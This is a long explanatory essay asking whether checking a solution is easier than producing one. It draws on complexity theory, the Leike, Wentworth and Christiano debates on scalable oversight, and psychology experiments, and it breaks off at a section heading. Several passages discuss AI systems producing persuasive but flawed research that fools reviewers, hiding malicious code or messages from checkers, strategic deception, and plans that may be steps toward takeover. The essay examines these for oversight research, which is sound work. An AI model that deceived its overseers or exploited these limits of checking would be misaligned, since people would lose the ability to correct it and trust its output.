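# Is it easier for people to check a solution than to produce one?

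## What does it mean to say that checking is easier than solving?

The idea that it is easier to check a solution than to produce one appears in computer science, philosophy, research on how people learn mathematics and, more recently, plans for keeping AI systems under human control. Producing means finding and writing a solution, such as an answer, a proof or a program, without seeing one first. Checking means deciding whether a given solution is correct. The idea looks obvious for some tasks and wrong for others, and people disagree about it partly because they mean different things by "easier".

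Sudoku is the usual example, and *Oversight*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, describes both solving and checking one. The solver has to fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9, which takes a good deal of trial and error. The checker reads through the 27 rows, columns and boxes of the completed grid for repeated digits and confirms that the printed clues haven't been changed, which requires no solving technique.

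The same is true of equations. Most people don't know how to solve a cubic equation such as x³ − 7x = 36. But if someone proposes x = 4, anyone who can multiply and subtract can confirm it: 4³ is 64, 7 × 4 is 28, and 64 − 28 is 36.

### Testing the answer, or following the argument

Substituting 4 into the equation is an outcome check: it tests the final answer directly and ignores how anyone arrived at it. Now change the task slightly and ask for a proof that 4 is the *only* real number that solves the equation. Substitution no longer settles the matter. Suppose someone offers this argument:

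> The equation can be written as (x − 4)(x² + 4x + 9) = 0. The second factor is a sum of positive terms, so it is never zero. Hence x − 4 = 0, and x = 4 is the only solution.

The conclusion is true and the factorisation is right, but the argument is faulty. When x is negative, 4x is also negative, so the second factor is not always a sum of positive terms. Rewriting that factor as (x + 2)² + 5, which is never less than 5, repairs the argument. Plotting the curve and counting its crossings would not reveal the fault. Finding it requires a reasoning check, which means judging whether each step follows and whether the steps together establish the claim.

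Checking a solution can take far less effort than finding one when a direct test exists. Cook (2024) remarks in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that people tend to assume the two take about the same effort, because they picture the checker retracing the solver's steps. His example is a number made by multiplying two 1000-digit primes. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them. There is often no such direct test for a medical diagnosis or a research paper.

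### Less knowledge, less time, fewer mistakes

"Easier" can mean that checking needs less knowledge. The equation is easier to check in this sense, since multiplication is enough. It can also mean that checking takes less time, as with the sudoku, or that people make fewer mistakes when they check than when they produce. Checking a solution can be easier than producing it in one sense and harder in another, but people arguing about the general claim switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph.

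Checking can take more time than solving but less knowledge. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that confirming every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Yet the fact-checker may well need less knowledge than the writer, since people can look up a date without understanding the subject. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, another of Wei's examples, takes about as much work as computing it and requires the same knowledge.

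A reviewer can read a program in far less time than its author spent writing it and still miss the bug that matters. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how people might supervise AI systems, takes it as common knowledge that people are bad at finding all the bugs in code, which is why so much buggy code exists. The time saved by code review therefore doesn't show that the review is reliable, and reliability is what an overseer should worry about.

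### What the scores measure

A person's solve rate is the share of problems for which they produce a correct solution. Measuring how well they check solutions takes two numbers, because a checker can accept a flawed solution or reject a correct one. The detection rate is the share of flawed solutions that the checker rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that the checker rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% but also a false rejection rate of 100%.

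Many studies merge the two into a single accuracy score, the share of right verdicts. On an even mix of correct and flawed solutions this is

accuracy = ½ × detection rate + ½ × (1 − false rejection rate).

Comparing checking accuracy directly with a solve rate is misleading because guessing works much better for checking. A person who has no idea how to solve a hard problem will score close to zero on producing a solution. If the same person has no idea how to check one either, they can still score 50% when half the solutions are correct, by tossing a coin, accepting everything or rejecting everything. This chance level depends on the share of correct solutions. If four in five are correct, accepting all of them scores 80%.

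Suppose, then, that a student solves 5% of a set of hard problems and gives the right verdict on 60% of an even mix of solutions to them. It looks as though she checks twelve times as well as she solves. But if she really knows the verdict in some share k of cases and guesses in the rest, then k + ½(1 − k) = 0.6, which makes k 20%. There is still a gap between 20% and 5%, though a much smaller one. (The correction assumes that she either knows or guesses, with no half-formed suspicions in between, so it is rough.)

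People can score higher at checking than at solving even if they can check only the problems they can solve. Suppose a student solves 40% of problems and checks each solution by solving the problem herself. When she succeeds and knows it, she compares answers. Otherwise she tosses a coin. On an even mix of correct and flawed solutions, her accuracy is 40% + 30% = 70%, well above both chance and her solve rate. To find out whether people can check solutions they could not have produced, researchers have to look at the problems those people failed to solve and see whether they reject flawed solutions more often than correct ones, which few comparisons of averages do.

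The detection rate also depends on which flaws the experimenter plants, so a high rate on obvious flaws is weak evidence that people can find subtle ones. In his talk, Leike proposes a test in which an experimenter takes a real question and answer, makes a second version of the answer with a subtle flaw, and shows each judge one of the two at random. The judge has to tell whether it is the original or, better, find the flaw. Someone in the audience objected that judges might pick up traces of the tampering without noticing the error itself. Leike granted that removing such clues could be hard. He also conceded that the flaws people had planted in an earlier experiment with summaries were not difficult to find.

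### Why the question matters for AI

Much of the training of current AI systems depends on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the system to produce outputs that this second model scores highly. This can take relatively few judgements. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, used about 50,000 comparisons for about 300,000 training episodes. Training also encouraged the model to learn any mistakes that people tended to make in those comparisons.

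This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Leike worries in the talk that AI systems will take on increasingly hard tasks while the difficulty that people can reliably judge stays roughly the same, so the feedback will eventually begin to fail. His example is a system that writes an entire code base. Scalable oversight means methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot do or judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. Another system might point out possible bugs, for instance, though somebody still has to decide whether each one is real. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the same aim "amplified oversight" and extends it to systems that surpass people in particular domains.

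### Leike's claim and what it rests on

The best-known form of this claim in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is Jan Leike's "Evaluation is easier than generation." Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and now does so at Anthropic, calls this a very general principle in a 2022 post. He argues that if it holds for alignment research, AI systems could produce that research and people could spend their time judging it.

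He argues mostly from examples. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and if they do, checking is formally easier than solving for a large class of problems. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Shoppers compare smartphones they could not build. Companies judge employees in a fraction of the time the job takes, and if they couldn't judge them, they would promote and fire people more or less at random.

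These examples support different claims. A scoreboard is a check on the outcome that someone designed into the game. The shopper is partly judging her own preferences, and she is the authority on those. The company example is about time, and Leike doesn't claim that its verdicts are very accurate. He also gives a counterexample to the shopper example. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell without laboratory equipment whether the pills contain what the label lists, and the market is full of poor products.

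Leike's most relevant example is academic peer review. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them (both accepting one sixteenth and both rejecting nine sixteenths), so the committees agreed more than chance would produce, but not by much. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, because they can share a blind spot. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

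He names exceptions, where producing something is easier than checking it. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. An audience member at his talk pointed out that the reverse is true of digital signatures, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can make it.

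Two of his caveats matter more for oversight. Solutions designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than those made in good faith, and a reviewer who suspects that a program is malicious cannot safely run it. In that situation, he writes, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Checking may therefore be no easier than solving when the reviewer cannot test the outcome.

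Leike also argues that alignment research is easier to judge than to produce, because otherwise a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution independently. That outcome does seem absurd, but the argument only shows that researchers can judge the work of other researchers. It leaves open whether someone who could not do such research at all could judge it, which is the case that matters once AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

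### Restatements since 2025

More recent versions of the claim are narrower. In July 2025, Wei claimed that *some* tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adopts Leike's goal of automated alignment research. Of the ways this research might fail, the paper first discusses problems of evaluation, including those that would arise with AI systems that are not working against anyone.

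Leike himself has added qualifications. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he is more optimistic than ever about alignment overall, but he describes the work so far as done "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models write. He reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks (tasks without clear criteria for success), even though his team's research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. In April 2026 he wrote on X that most alignment research is not very crisp and that evaluating it requires research taste.

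People cannot reliably check every kind of solution, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper separates crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, and then divides the fuzzy tasks by whether people judge them well. Anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus. On other fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of the next AI system, the paper argues that human judgement is systematically flawed, so approval no longer indicates correctness. It supports this argument with examples from the history of science but doesn't measure how often people detect errors. If the paper is right, more reviewers would not help much on such tasks, because they would tend to make the same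 mistakes.

### The doctor and the dinner guest

In the January 2026 post, Leike expects people to be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher because alignment is "our domain of expertise after all". The idea that judging something takes expertise in it is already in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates and Critias discuss whether there could be a general knowledge of knowledge, and whether someone who had it could tell a real doctor from a quack. Socrates thinks they could not. Such a person might see that the doctor has some kind of knowledge, but to test whether it is medicine, they would have to examine whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does is right, which takes medical knowledge. The judge would have to be a doctor too, just as other craftsmen can recognise only those who share their craft.

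In *Politics*, Aristotle considers nearly the same argument as an objection to letting ordinary citizens elect magistrates and hold them to account. The objection is that if physicians should answer only to physicians, magistrates should answer only to their peers. He allows that an intelligent person who has studied medicine can judge it as well as its professors, which weakens the link between judging and practising. He also thinks that many ordinary people may judge better together than a few experts. But his most direct reply is that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best one. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

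Socrates has in mind a reasoning check, which examines the doctor's words and acts. In this passage he never considers an outcome check, such as counting the patients who recover. Aristotle's judges all make outcome checks, by living in the house or eating the dinner. But a guest who can judge well whether the food is good is still a poor judge of whether it will make him ill tomorrow. Leike's supplement buyers are in roughly the same position.

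We can treat the two answers as hypotheses about people. If Plato's Socrates is right, people who could not have solved a problem should reject correct and flawed solutions at about the same rate. If Aristotle is right, they should reject flawed solutions clearly more often than correct ones whenever they can use the result and see how it turns out.

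## For which tasks is checking easier in theory?

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim that checking is easier than solving, and factoring illustrates it. To factor 8,633 by hand, you can try dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 23 primes fail and the 24th, 89, works, since 8,633 = 89 × 97. Anyone given those two factors can confirm them with one multiplication.

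As numbers get longer, the work of finding their factors grows much faster than the work of checking them. Finding a factor by trying each prime up to the number's square root takes at most 25 divisions for a four-digit number, 1,229 for an eight-digit number and about 5.8 million for a sixteen-digit number. Multiplying the factors to check them takes only about four times as many steps each time the length doubles.

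### P, NP and what nobody has proved

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, sorts problems by this kind of growth. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some method can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call such methods efficient.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is extra information, not too long, that an efficient method can use to confirm the answer. When the true answer is "no", nothing passes as a certificate. For example, "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is such a question, and 89 is its certificate.

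Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem efficiently can ignore the certificate and solve it again. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, concludes that checking never has to be harder than solving, provided we can choose what counts as a certificate. The stronger claim, that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve, is the conjecture that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved.

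Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either. The best known methods for ordinary computers are not efficient, but an efficient one could exist even if P and NP differ, because factoring may not be among the hardest problems in NP. Sudoku on grids of any size is one of the hardest, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for everything in NP. In 1994 Peter Shor published an efficient factoring method for quantum computers, though running it on very long numbers takes a large and reliable machine.

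The conjecture is also about worst cases. If it is true, every efficient method fails on some instances of the hardest problems. But those instances may be rare, and computers routinely solve very large practical cases of these problems. The conjecture doesn't apply to the ordinary nine-by-nine sudoku, because its size is fixed.

The checker in this theory is a machine that makes no mistakes. Multiplying two 1000-digit primes by the school method takes a million single-digit multiplications, which is easy for a computer. A person who got one in 10,000 of them wrong would make about a hundred mistakes. So "easy to check" in the sense of NP doesn't imply that people can do the checking.

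### The halting example

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people read far too much into P and NP. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So P ≠ NP, if true, would imply only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, which he considers a much less impressive claim.

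He then gives a task for which producing a solution is easier than checking one, which is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. A program that prints "hello" and ends will do. Checking means deciding whether a given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

If such a method existed, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program, works out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Contrary runs forever if the program would halt, and halts if the program would run forever. When given its own text, Contrary would therefore run forever if it halts and halt if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so the method can't exist.

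Wentworth's comparison is a little unfair, because the writer can choose an easy program, while the checker has to deal with every program anyone might write. It is easy to check that a program that just prints "hello" will halt. But another program might go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Deciding whether that program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

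Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected along these lines in the comments. He compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, while checking whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies requires precise instruments and settling what "tall" means. But if you ordered the pile, you can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, if you ordered a program that halts, you can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

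A checker who does this accepts a higher false rejection rate to keep her detection rate high. That is often worthwhile, but it only protects her if she notices when she can't judge a program. Wentworth replied that an adversary would look for cases that fool the checker, and she won't send back a program that she wrongly thinks is obvious.

How hard a solution is to check also depends partly on what the producer supplies with it. One commenter suggested semiprimes, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes, as a better example than halting programs. It is easy to make a semiprime by multiplying two primes, but checking that a large number is a semiprime seems to require factoring it. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and confirm that both are prime, and there are efficient methods for both steps.

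In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) recommends asking a language model for both an answer and a way to verify it. Programmers already do this when they ask for a program and a set of tests. The advice is sensible, but passing tests is a weaker certificate than a pair of prime factors, since the tests may not cover the case that matters.

### Claims that something is absent

Wentworth generalizes from the halting example that checking gets hard when a claim covers all possible inputs. The claim that a program has a bug has a short certificate, which is an input that makes the program fail. But a claim that the program has no bugs covers every input. If the program reads two 64-bit numbers, there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

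For programs that always finish quickly, the question "is this free of bugs?" belongs to a class called co-NP. In this class, "no" answers have short certificates, but "yes" answers may not. The claim that no better plan exists often has the same form, because one better plan would refute it but no single plan can prove it. Most computer scientists believe that some true claims in co-NP have no short certificates. This is also unproved, and a proof would show that P and NP differ.

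Some claims that something doesn't exist do have short certificates. The factorisation 89 × 97, with evidence that both numbers are prime, shows that 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 80. Cook mentions linear programming, which means finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. Suppose a bakery earns £3 on a tray of bread and £2 on a tray of cakes. It has room for 10 trays and has 16 kg of flour. A tray of bread takes 2 kg and a tray of cakes takes 1 kg. Six trays of bread and four of cakes earn £26. Can any other plan earn more?

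If b and c are the numbers of trays, the oven limit is b + c ≤ 10 and the flour limit is 2b + c ≤ 16. Adding these gives 3b + 2c ≤ 26, and 3b + 2c is the profit. So no plan can earn more than £26, and anyone who can add can confirm this without considering any other plan. Every linear programming problem that has a best plan has a certificate like this, but for most questions about software or strategy, nobody knows how to construct one.

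Christiano conceded in the same thread that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. But he argued that a correct claim to have found a security flaw is usually easy to verify, and that overseers will have AI systems to make such claims. Leike relies on the same point in his talk when he proposes that a second model should point out possible bugs. Christiano thinks delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, not a guarantee of catching all of it.

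Wentworth doubted that real flaws are always so easy to confirm. If some were too hard for people to recognise even after an explanation, people would mostly fail to notice those cases, so the lack of known examples tells us little. He offered juries as indirect evidence, since they are unreliable even though opposing lawyers point out the flaws in each other's cases. (Another commenter replied that juries may fail for other reasons, such as ignoring the official criteria.)

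Christiano answered that we should look at cases where the truth eventually comes out. Someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system, even if nobody understands the explanation. He had also looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks relatively easy for laypeople to recognise once someone pointed them out.

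That is one person's impression of a few examples, but the point about demonstrations is strong, since an attack that works is an outcome check. Such an attack still only confirms a flaw that somebody has found. Another commenter objected that an overseer can fix every problem an AI system reports without learning whether any remain, and would have to trust the system when it reports none.

### Questioning a powerful prover

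A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that some questions about AI plans may be harder still. Checking whether a plan contains a hidden message resembles a co-NP problem, and checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world may be closer to a problem in the complexity class PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the questions that a machine can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about games with a limited number of moves, such as whether White can force a win. To do so, White needs a good answer to every move Black could make throughout the game, and writing out the whole strategy could take more paper than exists.

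A checker can still test such claims through an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier chooses some questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check enormous totals like this. A tiny case shows how it works.

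If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula f(x, y) = 3x + y + 2xy has four values, which add up to 0 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 10. A dishonest prover claims that the total is 12.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x alone, with the two cases for y already added together. The true formula is 8x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 9. Those add up to 10 and would expose the lie, so the prover sends 8x + 2, whose values add up to 12.
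2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and puts it in for x. The prover's formula gives 42, so the prover must now defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 42. It is really 41.
3. The verifier asks for f(5, y) as a formula in y. The true one is 11y + 15. The prover needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 42, and sends 12y + 15.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The prover's formula gives 99. The verifier works out f(5, 7) herself, gets 92 and rejects the claim.

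Each answer commits the prover to another false claim, until the verifier reaches one she can check herself. The prover avoids being caught only if the verifier picks a random number at which the false formula and the true one give the same value. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so this is very unlikely when she picks from a large range.

The verifier could add up four cases directly, so the method isn't needed there. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ cases, but the conversation takes only 100 rounds. The verifier can also use the method to test some claims that a puzzle has no solution, by checking whether the number of solutions is zero.

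Adi Shamir soon extended the method to everything in PSPACE. The result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that a verifier can check by interactive proof. An efficient verifier can therefore check any PSPACE claim, with a tiny chance of error, by questioning a prover she doesn't trust. If computer scientists' conjectures are right, she can check far more this way than by reading a fixed certificate.

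This works only if the verifier does her own arithmetic without error, makes random choices that the prover can't predict, and can settle the final claim by herself. The prover must also commit to each answer before seeing the next question. Most importantly, someone must have stated the original claim exactly enough to turn it into a formula, and nobody knows how to do that for "this plan is safe". The result inspired proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge, but a human judge meets few of these conditions.

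### Is "easier than producing" enough?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much this supports handing their own work to AI. People may not be able to solve the whole alignment problem, so Leike (2022), in *Alignment MVP*, proposed the less ambitious goal of building a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to help find better solutions. Wentworth objected in the discussion of the post that selecting for research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer.

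He supported this with a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page documents that a human reviewer would accept as good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction will be correct, because correctness is a further complicated condition. Another commenter illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a promising proposal picked at random has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being correct.

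Christiano replied that the argument also applies to proposals that people write. It would mean that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment work, almost all of it is persuasive but bad, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He also found it suspicious that the conclusion didn't depend on the reviewer's ability. It seemed obviously wrong to him that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect. Wentworth agreed that they had found the crux. He thought people differ from AI systems because a person writing a proposal knows something about the process that produced it, and others can learn to judge that process too.

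Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of incorrect proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If half the proposals she receives are correct, then 90% of those she accepts are correct. If only one in a hundred is correct, the figure falls to about 8%. Catching 99.9% of incorrect proposals would bring it back to about 90%. So Christiano is right that better checking helps well before it is perfect. But Wentworth also has a point, because a reviewer who is good enough to check her colleagues' work may be nearly useless for checking a system that mostly produces persuasive errors. Counting possible documents doesn't tell us whether we have such a system, since neither people nor AI systems pick documents at random.

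Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thought that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. His example was AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning to recognise good ciphers, which included discovering kinds of attack. People still can't prove that AES is secure. Christiano saw "basically no question" that recognising good encryption systems is easier than creating them, even though people often make mistakes. AES's designers needed the knowledge of attacks as much as its reviewers did, so the example doesn't settle which task is easier. It does show how much work it can take to check that something doesn't exist, since a cipher is secure only if there is no practical attack on it.

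In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, published two years later, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to one belief he attributes to Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks that most of the goods in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. In the comments, he gives the example of sitting at a desk with an awkwardly placed screen. He adjusts his neck without noticing, and when it hurts later, it takes him some effort to work out why. He expects that alignment research people outsource to AI would be bad in ways that are just as easy to miss.

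Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that Wentworth had changed the claim from "checking is easier than producing" to "checking is easy". A refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample to the original claim only if making a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults.

Shah is right about what the claim means, but a purely comparative claim gives an overseer little reassurance. If writing a safe system took a thousand years of human work and checking it took a hundred, checking would be ten times easier but still far too slow. Shah argues for delegation on other grounds. Suppose people have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and must align systems four times as smart as people. If they have aligned the current systems, those systems' help will improve their chances. If they haven't, more research by people alone is unlikely to make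 much difference.

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth had gone from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all or most important properties are hard to verify". Wentworth replied that he didn't need the stronger claim. He argued that if people's survival depends on being sure of even one hard-to-verify property of a system, they can't safely outsource its alignment. The properties he suggested include strategic deception and whether the system builds another AI.

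This reasoning is sound if "hard to verify" means that people cannot become confident enough by any route, because successful checks of other properties can't make up for the missing one. But when a property is hard to check by examining the finished system, people may find evidence about it elsewhere. Xu pointed out that developers can study how often their training process produces deceptive systems, and stop until they understand it better. He thought the chance of successfully selecting against deception was pretty low at the current level of understanding, though. Whether one property blocks delegation therefore depends on how good this indirect evidence is, and people can't judge that from arguments about the relative difficulty of checking and producing.

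Christiano didn't reply to the 2024 post. One commenter noted that he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after joining the US government, so his published arguments may not match his current views.

Complexity theory doesn't settle the dispute either. Wentworth writes in the comments that most real-world problems are outside NP. He couldn't write an exact test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values, and even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that it was, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct. Another commenter replies that choosing a refrigerator is outside NP only because nobody has stated it as a formal problem. If somebody could write a formula that scored each refrigerator, choosing one would be trivial. This seems right, because P and NP classify exactly stated problems, and much of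 the difficulty in checking real work is stating the problem exactly.

### Sorting tasks by how checkable they are

It may be more useful, then, to ask which features make a task easy to check. Wei lists five:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many can be checked at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, as well as sorted into right and wrong.

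Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. One task with all five features is finding the smallest hexagon that fits around eleven hexagons of side one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best, works on problems of this kind. He predicted in 2025 that AI would solve every solvable problem with these features within a few years.

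In his view, a task can be made easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does nearly the same for a programming exercise. But somebody has to prepare the key or the tests first, and preparing an answer key usually means solving the problem.

As evidence for the law, Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he also notes that benchmarks which lack the first four features struggle to become popular, so the record consists almost entirely of checkable tasks and can't show how AI does on the rest. Wentworth's complaint about NP is similar. The law also concerns training, where a computer usually does the checking. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. A layperson can check that the buttons work but can't tell whether the site leaks passwords.

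In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research succeeds when it improves a measurement, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, researchers must judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further predictions or with mathematics. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because neither experiments nor formal methods help much and people can only think and argue about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

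This ranking depends on how an idea can be tested, however abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but astronomers could check its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research in his sense. He places much of alignment research in normal science. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he adds that alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists and neuroscientists because they can read and change every part of the system they study and repeat experiments quickly.

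Other alignment work is conceptual, such as devising overall strategies or arguing that a new system is safe to build when a failed test could be catastrophic. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, as observing that the effective altruism community had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano. Their readers still couldn't tell who was right, even though both were honest humans.

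Carlsmith calls the ranking rough and highly simplified, and he bases it on his impression of how well each field has progressed. He doesn't measure how often checkers catch errors or how often they reject correct solutions. Long disagreement shows that many people in a field must be wrong, but not how often a careful reader would spot a particular error.

He plans to automate the testable research first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on scalable oversight. He admits that such experiments are harder to run on questions like those in philosophy, where the true answer is harder to determine and people agree less about what good work looks like.

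## When do people recognise an answer they could not find?

Theory can show that a quick check exists, but not whether people will use it. The bat-and-ball problem is a good test of whether they do, because it is easy to get wrong even though an answer takes very little effort to check. Shane Frederick included it in his Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three problems meant to test whether people question their first thought.

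In the problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The question is what the ball costs.

Most people answer 10 cents. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which is too much. If the ball costs 5 cents, the bat costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10, which is correct. Adding up the prices is an outcome check, and almost any adult can do it.

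Many people never make this check, or make it and draw the wrong conclusion. Andrew Meyer and Frederick ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem, according to the abstract quoted in the blog post *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023). A second post, *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), quotes the main findings. Only 13% of a control group solved the problem, and 23% did so after a warning that many people miss it. In other experiments, a hint that the answer was not 10 cents raised solve rates by 16 to 23 percentage points, but many participants, sometimes most, still failed. Meyer and Frederick call those who recover after the hint "careless" and those who don't "hopeless".

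They also tested recognition more directly. When they asked people to consider whether the answer could be 5 cents, which is correct, only 31% gave that answer. When they told people the answer and asked them to enter it, 77% did. *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* reproduces this second question, with the prices in whole dollars, and it ends by asking for the number 5, so some of the other 23% were probably not reading. But even if we allow for this by leaving out 23% of the people asked to consider 5 cents, only two in five of the rest gave the right answer.

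Meyer and Frederick suggest that people check their answers only roughly. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more, people can accept the wrong answer of 10 cents for the ball because the resulting difference, 90 cents, is close to a dollar. If the bat costs only 10 cents more, the same careless subtraction gives a ball at $1.00 and a bat at 10 cents, which is obviously wrong because the ball costs more than the bat. As Meyer and Frederick reduced the stated price difference, people slowed down and the solve rate rose from 14% to 57%.

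These people were mostly checking their own answers, though, and had little reason to doubt them. They might do better if someone disagreed and explained why.

### Four cards and a group

Psychologists have often studied this with the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

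People often choose the A and the 4, but the right answer is the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 or the K could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have odd or even numbers. Checking this answer requires following a short argument about whether anything on the back of each card could break the rule.

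In *Collaborative reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil asked people to discuss the task in small groups. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that 70% to 80% of them then solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone.

If only one or two people in ten find the answer alone, most members of the successful groups would have failed by themselves. Yet they endorsed the right answer and rarely let the more popular wrong one prevail. We would expect this if people can recognise an answer they could not find.

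But recognition may not explain the whole gain. If each person has a 15% chance of finding the answer, there is a 56% chance that at least one member of a group of five will find it. At 20% per person, the chance rises to 67%. Groups that succeeded only by adopting a member's right answer would therefore fall somewhat short of 70% to 80%. Some groups probably produced the answer together as well as checking it.

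People can also improve at this task without cooperative discussion. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* reports that competitive auctions produced learning effects as large as those in ordinary groups. It attributes them to pooled information and to payoff feedback, which lets participants see from their earnings how they are doing. Using this feedback is closer to checking an outcome than to following an argument.

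In six studies reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked participants to solve the selection task and estimate how well others would do. Most participants, including specialists, expected group discussion to help less than it does.

### What the checker has to know already

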